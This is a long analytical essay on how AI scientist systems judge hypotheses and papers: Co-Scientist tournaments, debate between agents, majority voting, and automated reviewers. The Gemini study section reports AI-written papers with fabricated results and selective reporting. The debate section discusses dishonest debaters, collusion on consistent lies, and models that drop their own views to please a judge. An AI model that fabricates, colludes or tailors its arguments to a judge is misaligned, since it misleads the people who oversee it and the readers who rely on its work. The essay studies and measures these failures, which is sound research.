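The dispute is about how much of the hypothesis earlier papers had already revealed. Penadés's own group had reported in 2023 that elements of this family take the tails of viruses to spread. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had received that paper. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already been published in different places, and that Co-Scientist had put them together.

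On this account, the remaining step was fairly short, but the team was slow to take it because they believed that an element could only take tails from a virus infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer because it didn't share this assumption, or because it overlooked the reason for it. In Longino's account of criticism, outsiders are similarly useful because they don't share a group's assumptions. The case is fairly good evidence that the system can combine published findings in a way that specialists had missed, but much weaker evidence that it can propose an idea whose components aren't already in the literature.

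This test of the ranking has one clear advantage over GPQA, which is that the answer was unpublished, so the judge could not have learned it in training. Co-Scientist also ranked its explanations before anyone compared them with the team's result. But a random ordering of five explanations that included the right one would still put it first one time in five. Showing that the ranking helps would take many such cases, including those where the right answer came fourth or was missing.

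### Ideas judged on paper and ideas carried out

Comparing judgement with results is cheaper in machine-learning research, because the experiments need only computers and people's time. Mishra and colleagues showed 20 researchers two anonymous solutions to the same research problem and asked which was better. In most comparisons, one solution came from a language model and the other from a paper submitted to a 2026 conference, which was too recent for the models to have seen.

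Excluding ties, the researchers judged the model's solution more likely to solve the problem in 73.5% of comparisons and more original in 65.2%. Feasibility ratings did not differ significantly. The human solutions came from papers whose authors had carried them out, but nobody then carried out the models' solutions. Perhaps many of the untested solutions really are better, but they also have an advantage because any problems that would appear in practice haven't yet been found.

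*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compares research ideas from a language model and from human experts after researchers have carried them out. In an earlier study with more than 100 researchers in language processing, experts had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from other experts, though slightly less feasible. For the new study, the team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea written by either a model or a human expert. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

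Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on every measure the reviewers used. The model's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Readers have little evidence to dispute a large improvement promised in a written idea. Once someone has run the experiment, reviewers can see whether the improvement appeared and whether the comparison was fair.

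The study covers only 43 projects in a single field, and the ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the gap may well have changed. It also tested human experts' judgement, not an Elo tournament. But judge models are usually measured against human experts. If a judge model learns to imitate experts' preferences between written proposals, as Robin's does, it will probably also learn to overrate proposals that read well but turn out worse than expected.

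This study is more informative than the leukaemia tests because it assigned ideas to researchers at random. The researchers didn't pick the ideas they thought would work, so weak ideas had the same chance of a proper trial as strong ones.

### The August 2026 Gemini study

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes a newer version of Co-Scientist that not only proposes hypotheses but also plans experiments, works with laboratory equipment and writes papers. In principle, the results of experiments can then correct the system's own judgements.

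In materials science, the system worked with a partly automated reactor to find a safer way of making MXenes, sheet materials a few atoms thick that chemists usually make by hazardous etching. The product had a layered structure resembling the target, but its atomic structure still needs confirming. Getting this result took 25 rounds of human feedback, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarising a report by The Decoder. The system also produced recipes for growing three semiconductor films, and each recipe worked at the first attempt. The crystals were smaller and less even than those from optimised recipes, and nobody yet knows whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

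In biology, the system predicted the patterns that colonies of engineered *E. coli* form at different concentrations of a chemical. Its predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements on three of four shape features. The system had only to predict results for conditions between those it already had data on, which is easier than predicting how a new organism would behave.

The computing experiment provides the most evidence about judge models. Working largely alone, Co-Scientist designed a system that answers medical questions by generating many candidate answers and refining them. The system beat six leading models on HealthBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades responses to medical conversations. Three physicians then compared the system's answers with those of the underlying Gemini model, without knowing which was which. TechFeed reports that they found the system had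 a statistically significant advantage in only one of nine categories, a lower risk of harmful answers. The automatic grader's scores agreed only weakly with the physicians' judgements.

A lower risk of harm is probably the most important of the nine categories, and three physicians could easily have missed smaller improvements in the others. But if each category was tested separately at the usual 5% level, without correcting for multiple tests, the chance of at least one significant result would be up to 37% even if the two systems were equally good. Either way, the physicians saw a much smaller improvement than the benchmark had suggested. A hypothesis tournament has the same weakness if its judge disagrees with experts to a similar degree.

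Schmidgall's team also had the system write papers from start to finish, and 30 experts wrote 450 blinded reviews of them. TechFeed reports that there were 150 papers, and that the main results were fabricated in 4% of those from the full system, 46% of those written with its reliability modules switched off, and 90% of those from a competing system. One of these modules compares the numbers in a paper with the logs of the code meant to produce them, and removes claims that don't match. The logs record what happened, so the check doesn't depend on whether a claim sounds right. Some papers still described methods that differed from the code, or reported only the favourable results. Comparing numbers with logs can't detect selective reporting if every number in the paper is genuine.

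The study goes considerably further than testing a few drugs from a list, but Google's researchers still selected the projects it reports. In *No. 023* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, Torres (2026) compares it with Terminal-Bench Science, a benchmark from the same month with 70 tasks that working researchers took from their own projects. The best agent passed about 30% of them. Torres considers the two results consistent because these methods are solving narrow, well-defined problems while general scientific competence remains far off.

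### The missing experiment

A direct test of the ratings would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could let Co-Scientist finish a tournament on a question such as which existing drugs suppress a certain line of leukaemia cells, then record the final ranking where nobody can change it. They would divide the list into, say, five bands by rank and draw the same number of drugs at random from each. Laboratory staff who don't know the ranks would then test all the drugs in the same way, using a definition of success fixed in advance. The results should not go back to the system until the last test is finished, because they would alter the ranking being tested.

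The result could be reported as an AUC, using laboratory success in place of a known answer. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that ratings predict success no better than chance, and the tournament would be wasting computing time. Sampling hypotheses from every rating band would also show how success varies with rating. A tournament might be good at filtering out bad ideas but unable to rank the good ones, in which case scientists should take the top half of the list seriously and ignore the exact ranks.

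If the ratings predict success well, testing this would take a manageable number of drugs. If half of the top-ranked drugs worked and a fifth of the bottom-ranked ones did, testing about 40 from each group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. If the rates were 50% and 40%, the same chance would require nearly 400 from each group, but a ranking that weak would be of little use to a scientist who can test only five drugs.

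It would be useful to add drugs that experts picked from the top band, and others that experts picked without seeing the list. Comparing the experts' picks from the top band with random picks from that band would show how much of the earlier tests' success came from the people who drew up the shortlist.

The main obstacle is cost. Most of the effort would go into hypotheses that the system itself rated poorly, and few scientists want to spend laboratory time on those. Zitnik contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where every test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Testing drugs on cell lines is among the cheaper cases, since laboratories routinely screen hundreds of compounds at once. A hypothesis about how a disease develops over ten years could not be tested this way at all.

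Using unpublished results would be a cheaper alternative. Many laboratories have findings they haven't yet published, as Penadés did. If a hundred of them registered their questions and sealed their answers beforehand, Co-Scientist could rank its explanations for each question, and the organisers could count how often the right one ranked first, ranked lower or never appeared. They would have to publish every case, including the failures.

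Google DeepMind has some of the resources to do either. It has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and says it pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped produce. Using part of that money to test randomly chosen lower-ranked hypotheses would begin to supply the missing comparison.

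## Debate between agents

Co-Scientist simulates debates both to write hypotheses and to decide matches between them. In AI safety research, "debate" means a contest in which two models argue before a less informed judge. These procedures differ in who argues, who decides and what they produce, so a successful test of one is only weak evidence for the others.

### Three procedures with the same name

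The earlier leukaemia hypothesis was that a drug that stops cells from dealing with misfolded proteins will kill leukaemia cells. An AI scientist system could examine it through a discussion, a match debate or an adversarial debate.

In a discussion, agents cooperate to write a hypothesis. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt for this, which gives a Gemini model the role of an expert talking with other experts. On the first turn the model proposes three different hypotheses. On each later turn it reads the transcript, asks about anything unclear, looks for weaknesses and writes an improved version. The discussion usually takes three to five turns, and at most ten. The misfolding idea might start as a general claim about leukaemia and end with a named compound, a cell line and a dose. Because no expert has to win, none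 has a reason to defend a bad idea or much reason to attack a popular one.

A match debate compares two finished hypotheses. Suppose the rival idea is that a cholesterol-lowering drug will starve leukaemia cells of something they need to grow. The Gemini model receives both hypotheses with their reviews and simulates a panel of experts with no prior bias towards either. One expert might point out that doctors have prescribed the cholesterol drug for decades and know its side effects. Another might object that killing the cells would take a far higher dose than patients can tolerate. After a few turns, the model names the better hypothesis. In the system's pseudocode, a scientist defends each hypothesis, but in the full prompt the experts don't take sides. In both versions, one model writes every expert's lines and the verdict.

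In an adversarial debate, two agents argue for opposite answers to a question that the judge could not easily answer alone, and the judge picks a winner. For example, they might debate whether the misfolding drug spares healthy bone marrow at a dose that kills leukaemia cells. The first agent argues that it does, because leukaemia cells make more protein and so depend more on the process the drug blocks. The second replies that healthy antibody-producing cells also make a lot of protein. The first agrees, but argues that a patient can manage without those cells for a few weeks. The second then quotes a measurement in which the drug killed healthy marrow stem cells and leukaemia cells at the same dose. Even a judge who knows little about leukaemia can check that the quotation is genuine and answers the question.

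### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adversarial debate as a way to train models whose answers people cannot check directly. In this zero-sum game, two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, an agent does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie.

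Debate is supposed to expose a lie because the lie has to fit many facts, and the opponent can pick the one it fits worst. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. Alice also has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice splits it again, and Bob again picks the part with the error. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which is the only one the judge has to check.

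Irving and colleagues put this in terms of computational complexity. Let $H$ be a judge that can do only quick checks, meaning checks whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. Alice can win the debate about a question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, she can open with a statement that lets her answer whatever Bob replies, and keep answering until the judge accepts. If both debaters play perfectly and make a polynomial number of statements, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without the debaters, the same judge could settle only problems that can be solved quickly.

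"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest agent took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% if the dishonest agent did not have to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start. An agent defending a vague hypothesis is similarly free to change its claim during a debate.

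The argument needs several assumptions, and research questions put most of them under strain:

- The judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion.
- The two agents are about equally strong. A much stronger agent could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Two copies of one model are equally strong, but they are also likely to miss the same flaws.
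- The honest agent can find the flaw. Some arguments are so long and tangled that neither side can locate the mistake. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) leaves open whether such "obfuscated arguments" will become an obstacle on harder questions.
- The dispute comes down to one decisive point. Scientific conclusions often rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and a debate that follows a single line of argument may weigh them badly.
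- The decisive fact is available. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. An untested drug is in much the same position.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) argues that a compelling lie backed by misleading arguments may defeat the correct answer on some questions, such as which of two immigration policies is better for society.

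### Judges who have not read the story

In the first tests with people, human debaters argued for one or two turns about a reading test and did not significantly improve the accuracy of human judges, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success on the same test with language models as debaters. The questions are about long science-fiction stories, and each has one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. The debaters argued for three rounds, and a tool marked every quotation that came from the text.

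For comparison, the team also had a single adviser argue for one answer while the judge asked it questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges' accuracy was as follows:

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The team then made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser did. This is fairly direct evidence for Irving's claim, because greater debating skill must have helped the correct side more than the wrong one. However, every answer was in the story, and the debaters could prove what the story said.

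In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether this carries over to other questions. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was often a weaker model.

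Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks, but they acknowledge that this is a weak comparison because the adviser was wrong half the time. A judge answering alone is a better baseline. Compared with that, debate helped when a text was hidden from the judge, though letting the judge read the text helped more. On the other tasks, debate gave the weaker judges a small advantage or none.

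The team also let the agents choose which answer to defend. A single adviser convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge was much better at rejecting a wrong choice and only slightly worse at accepting a right one. Debate therefore seems more useful for protecting against confident mistakes than for raising accuracy in general.

Google's team cites Khan's study as the basis for Co-Scientist's match debates, but those debates only loosely resemble the study's. In Co-Scientist, one model plays both the experts and the judge, and nothing is hidden from the judge. Khan's team also tried a few tasks that are closer to a hypothesis tournament, with no hidden text and the same model as debater and judge. Kenton and colleagues note that on these tasks, Khan's team found debate no better than answering directly.

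### Debaters and judges with opinions

Scientists usually have views about a hypothesis before they hear arguments for it, and language models often do too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with a single adviser on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Model judges gained more from a correct adviser than from a debate, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the adviser was confidently wrong. Debate gave steadier results, especially for the weaker judge.

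Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied debaters' own beliefs in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They point out that lying means saying what one believes to be false, so a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer might defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the right one. They asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They repeated and reworded each question and dropped it if any model answered inconsistently, which left 145 questions. The models then debated both sides of these, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

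All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation may be that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which model argued for it or how well, so debaters who agreed with the judge would win more often when arguing for what they believed. The questions have no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether the winning side was right.

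Two other results matter more for hypothesis tournaments. When the team told a model what sort of person the judge was, it often abandoned its own view for one the judge would like. When GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing who wrote them, it rated those that went against the writer's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. An agent that knows what the judge favours may therefore drop a hypothesis it considers right and argue very well for another.

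In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures of debate to the agents' incentives. Agents that compete send misleading messages to win, while agents that seek consensus drop informative disagreements. Their alternative rewards both agents for helpful and truthful messages, and it consistently outperformed earlier debate methods on tasks such as finding errors.

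Irving and colleagues had rejected the idea of rewarding both sides for honesty, because the agents could collude on lies that are consistent with each other. Both teams may be right, because Chen's agents follow instructions for only one debate, whereas Irving's proposal is to train agents over many games, which would give them time to learn that collusion increases their reward.

### Who comes first

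Which item appears first, or which debater speaks last, can affect the result of a comparison. In Carro's study, the debater who spoke second won too often in nearly every pairing, since it could answer an opponent who could not reply. Having both speak at once removes that advantage. The effect of an item's position is less predictable. *BioDisco* reports an advantage for the item the judge read first, while one of the Gemini models in Co-Scientist tended to choose the second idea, so no fixed correction would work for both.

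The order in which hypotheses are presented can have a large effect on ratings. If two hypotheses are equally good but the one listed second wins 60% of the time, always being listed second adds about 70 Elo points to a hypothesis's rating. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise, which more matches will reduce. But if the system always lists the newer hypothesis second, newer hypotheses will rise even when they are no better, and the system will appear to be improving.

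The simplest remedy for order bias is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped, as Khan's team did. Co-Scientist relies on its debate prompt instead. Gottweis and colleagues compared this prompt with a simple one that asks for a brief rationale and a verdict, using pairs of ideas in which one was correct. On 2,000 pairs chosen regardless of rating, the two prompts did equally well with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the debate prompt did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 1,800 pairs of highly rated ideas, the debate prompt did better with both models. It also almost eliminated the advantage of being presented second. These results support Co-Scientist's practice of reserving debates for matches near the top of the ranking.

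It's less clear whether the arguing itself causes the gain. With the debate prompt, the model writes several turns of analysis before it decides, while the simple prompt includes an instruction to be concise. Longer analysis might produce the same gain without simulated experts. Testing a third prompt, for an equally long analysis by one expert, would separate the two explanations.

### Discussion compared with a vote

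Most research on multi-agent debate studies something close to a discussion. Several agents, often copies of one model, answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and finally vote. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) found that this did not reliably beat methods that sample several answers and combine them without discussion. Debate did better after tuning, and adjusting how readily the agents agree could make it outperform every other method they tried.

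*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested the effects of voting and debate separately on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy for two small open models, using the version of debate in which every agent reads every answer.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, immediate vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, two rounds of discussion, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
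| Five agents, five rounds of discussion, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Most of the benefit came from voting. Discussion added nothing overall, and longer discussions did worse. Arithmetic strongly affects the averages, though. On that task, the Qwen agents were right 99% of the time when they voted immediately and 76% after two rounds of discussion. Without arithmetic, both methods score about 73% for Qwen, while voting stays 2.5 points ahead for Llama.

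Choi and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why discussion might not help. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and picks answers in proportion to the weights. Whenever it reads another agent's answer, it adds one to the weight of that answer. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads the answer of an identical copy. With probability 0.6 the copy is right and the weights become 4 and 2. Otherwise they become 3 and 3. The agent's average chance of being right afterwards is

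$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

When an agent debates copies of itself, its confidence in the correct answer stays the same on average, because a copy is right no more often than the agent itself. Individual agents become more or less confident, but these changes cancel out. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale.

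A vote does better because it combines separate attempts. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 25 agents, this rises to 85%. If the five agents first read all the answers and then answer again, each is still right 60% of the time, but their answers are more alike, so their vote is right only about 67% of the time.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Irving and colleagues deny this. Which assumption is better probably depends on the question. A correct proof can persuade a whole group once one member has found it, whereas a correct guess about an untested drug looks much like an incorrect one. Choi and colleagues got better results from discussion when they changed the procedure to give correct answers more influence,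 but when a system is working on an open question, nobody yet knows which answers are correct.

Debate also has the drawback of using three to five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a single agent, according to *iMAD* (2025). The single agent was often already right, and debate sometimes replaced its correct answer with a wrong one. *iMAD* therefore starts a debate only when one seems likely to help. Better designs may also exist, because *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, concludes that the field settled on its usual design by convention, without systematically comparing alternatives.

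Free-form hypotheses rarely have a majority answer, but a match between two hypotheses has only two possible results, so it is easy to decide by vote. With the compute needed for one debate, a system could probably run three or more short comparisons, some with the hypotheses in each order, and take the majority result. Debate is worth using only if it judges matches better than this vote does.

### Shared errors

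The gains from voting shrink when the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ equally good judges score a hypothesis, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. If a single judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the average score has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

With $m$ independent judges the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

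$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Five judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, by the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. The formula applies to averaged scores, but it's a reasonable guide for votes too.

Choi's results suggest that copies of one model can make many of the same errors. On questions about professional medicine, a single Qwen agent was right 78.7% of the time and a vote of five was right 79.4% of the time. If the agents' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right at least 93% of the time. On arithmetic, voting raised accuracy from 81% to 99%. Arithmetic slips differ from one attempt to the next, so the other agents can outvote them, but a gap in medical knowledge is there every time. Judging a leukaemia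 hypothesis is surely more like answering the medical questions.

Mixing model families should help if different companies' models have different weaknesses. If errors correlated at 0.8 within a family and 0.3 between two families, one judge from each family would count as 1.5 independent judges, while any number from a single family would count as at most 1.25. This assumes both families are equally good. Adding a much weaker model could reduce accuracy more than its independence improves it.

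The experimental evidence on mixing different models is encouraging but indirect. Chen's cooperative method beat earlier debate methods across pairs of different models, but the test didn't compare mixed pairs with unmixed ones. Choi and colleagues also tested mixed groups, and still found voting as effective as discussion. Gottweis and colleagues had two OpenAI models and two Google models rank the output of Co-Scientist and three other systems on 15 research goals. All four judges preferred Co-Scientist on average, whereas human experts preferred it only slightly. Co-Scientist's work may have been better, or the four models may all favour long, detailed proposals. Their agreement is consistent with both explanations, and in either case it is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

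### What human opponents can do

The simulated experts in a Co-Scientist match debate all have the same training and the same documents, and none has a stake in the outcome. In a debate between human scientists, a haematologist who doubts the misfolding hypothesis may have treated patients with a similar drug, or have unpublished measurements from cells that the other side never used. If the haematologist also has a rival theory to defend, they will probably keep looking for a flaw after a neutral panel would have stopped.

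Human opponents can also get new evidence. In 2011, physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Theorists had good reasons to think the result was wrong, but they could not find the error by argument alone. The team eventually found a badly connected cable, and another detector in the same laboratory measured a normal speed.

The case of KIRA6, the "novel" leukaemia drug that worked in Google's laboratory tests, shows that an experiment can reveal what a written argument misses. Co-Scientist's proposal argued that a mutation in a leukaemia cell line called MOLM-13 would make those cells especially sensitive to the drug. The system's own review rated it as plausible that the drug would harm leukaemia cells more than healthy ones, but recommended careful testing. In the experiment, the concentration needed to halve cell viability was 10 nanomolar for a different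 leukaemia line, 180 for the non-leukaemic control cells and 1,750 for MOLM-13. The drug was therefore almost ten times less potent against MOLM-13 than against the control cells.

A simulated panel could have argued about MOLM-13 for a hundred turns without learning this. Debate between opposing agents would be more like a human controversy if the agents had different data and each could request an experiment whose result they predict differently.

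## Reviewer agents that accept or reject papers

A reviewer agent judges one paper at a time and decides whether to accept or reject it, whereas tournaments and debates compare hypotheses with each other. In The AI Scientist, the Automated Reviewer makes this decision about the finished manuscript at the end of each run.

### How the Automated Reviewer reaches a decision

The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, the OpenAI model that also generates Robin's hypotheses. Its prompt contains the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Ordinary software extracts the text from a paper's PDF, and the model lists the paper's strengths and weaknesses, votes to accept or reject it, and gives scores for soundness, presentation, contribution, overall quality and its own confidence.

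The model reviews the paper five times with the same prompt, so the reviews differ only because its output is partly random. The same model then acts as area chair, the senior member of a conference committee who weighs the reviews and makes a decision. Its instructions are to be critical and cautious, look for consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion.

In tests by Yamada and colleagues, using five reviews was the only technique that improved every measure of performance, though the gains were smaller than the margins of error. Errors that the reviews share remain, as they do in a vote among copies of one model.

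The agent has less information than a careful referee could use. It doesn't search the literature, so it judges novelty from the model's memory, an approach that worked poorly for Co-Scientist's reviewer. It also doesn't see the code or the experiment logs. Yamada's team withheld them because human referees usually judge only the final paper and the team wanted a fair comparison.

### Agreement with conference committees

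The team compared the agent's decisions with those of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. One set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. The model may have seen some of these papers, and the decisions on them, in training. Another set contained papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended.

The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees, neither of which knew about the other. Yamada's team treated one committee's decisions as correct and counted how often the other agreed.

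| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

- The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would have accepted.
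- The false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would have rejected.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts, and rejected papers that it also rejects. A coin toss gets 0.5, and so does a reviewer that rejects everything. Ordinary accuracy would give the latter 0.65 on the older ICLR papers, simply because most of them were rejections.
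- The F1 score combines two other shares: how many of the reviewer's acceptances are correct, and how many of the good papers it accepts. It is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low.

Sakana AI says that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". It does match on balanced accuracy, and the samples are large enough to make a gap of more than about six points unlikely. But the agent and the human committee make opposite mistakes. The committee rejected about half of the papers it should have accepted, while the agent accepts about half of those it should reject.

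The agent's lead on F1 is less impressive than it looks because F1 tends to be higher when more of the papers are good. Of the 2025 ICLR papers, 44% were accepted, compared with 27% of the papers in the NeurIPS experiment. A reviewer that accepted everything would get an F1 of 0.61 on the ICLR papers and 0.42 on the NeurIPS ones. The agent and the human committee each beat the baseline for their own set of papers by 0.06 or 0.07. Yamada's team acknowledges that the difference between the two sets could explain the agent's higher score.

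Both comparisons count a decision as correct if it matches a committee's decision, which may itself be wrong. Suppose half the papers are good, and two committees each judge 78% of papers correctly, with unrelated errors. They would agree on only 66% of papers. Human committees may therefore be considerably more accurate than their score of 0.66. The same could be true of the agent, unless it agrees with people partly because it learned their biases, such as a preference for fashionable topics.

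### What gets through the gate

An AI scientist system that writes papers cheaply needs a gate that stops the bad ones. How well a gate works depends on how many of the arriving papers are good. If that share is $\pi$, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, the share of good papers among those accepted is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

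Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted papers are good. With the error rates from the older ICLR papers, the Automated Reviewer accepts 83 of the good papers and 405 of the 900 bad ones, so 17% of the papers it accepts are good. With the false positive rate from 2025, the share falls to 15%. A committee with the human error rates would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, so 24% of the papers it accepts would be good.

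A reader could not rely on acceptance by either the agent or the committee, and both do worse when good papers are rarer. If one paper in 100 is good, fewer than 3% of the papers that either accepts are good. If 35 in 100 are good, as in the older ICLR sample, 50% of the papers the agent accepts are good, compared with 60% for the committee.

The agent is better than the committee at choosing which papers to reject. Of the 512 papers it rejects in the first example, 17 are good, or about 3%. The committee rejects 799, of which 52 are good, or 6.5%. It would therefore make more sense to use the agent as a first filter and have people judge the remaining papers. If the agent's errors and the committee's were unrelated, a committee reading the 488 papers that the agent passed would accept about 109, and 37% of those would be good. The committee would have about half as many papers to read, but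 the process would accept 40 good papers instead of the 48 that the committee would accept alone.

The agent's high false positive rate partly reflects how strict it is, which a designer can change. Yamada's team tried several models and also told o4-mini what to do when it was unsure. The last column shows the formula's result for a pool in which one paper in ten is good.

| Single review by | False positive rate | False negative rate | Good papers among those accepted |
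|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.03 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.88 | 31% |
| o4-mini | 0.45 | 0.15 | 17% |
| o4-mini, told to accept if unsure | 0.88 | 0.00 | 11% |
| o4-mini, told to reject if unsure | 0.18 | 0.41 | 27% |

Many of these rates have margins of error of around ten points, so the last column is rough. GPT-4o has the highest figure in that column because it accepts almost no papers, good or bad. Comparing the versions of o4-mini is more useful. Telling it to reject when unsure made its errors resemble those of the human committee, while its balanced accuracy stayed about the same. The team kept the original prompt because neither instruction meaningfully improved overall performance. For screening a large number of mostly weak papers, the stricter prompt looks like the better choice.

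### Finding the error in the paper

All of these figures measure agreement with past decisions. A reviewer agent could match those decisions fairly often based on how polished a paper is, how many experiments it has and whether its topic is popular, without checking any equations.

Planting errors in papers tests reviewers more directly. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100 and cited papers credited with the opposite of what they found. Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers, and a panel of language models from three companies decided which errors each review pointed out.

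The results varied widely by model and prompt. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Longer instructions on what to check raised Gemini's figure to 37.3%. The best result was 81.1%, which GPT-5.5 achieved on the machine-learning papers with the longer instructions. AI reviewers therefore don't share a single error rate, and the Automated Reviewer was not among the twelve tested.

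OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, scored lowest. It found 1.1% of the astrophysics errors and 1.7% of those in machine learning, the field its training reviews came from. Training on conference reviews evidently did not teach this model to find mistakes, though a larger model with the same training might do better.

On clean copies of the papers, the judges found fewer than 10% of most systems' objections clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems, so an author would have to check each one.

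Planted errors are also easier to define than many real weaknesses, such as missing controls, poor interpretation and lack of novelty, which the benchmark leaves out. One of The AI Scientist's own papers, for example, proposes a change to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and calls a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 a "3.3% improvement". Yamada's team, who know this field, thought the method worked, but perhaps not for the reasons the paper gave. The Automated Reviewer raised fair objections, such as the use of only very simple data, but caught only some of what the team considered the paper's real shortcomings.

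### The workshop test

Yamada's team also had human referees judge the system's papers. The team submitted three manuscripts to a 2025 ICLR workshop on how deep learning falls short in practice, with permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers. The referees knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

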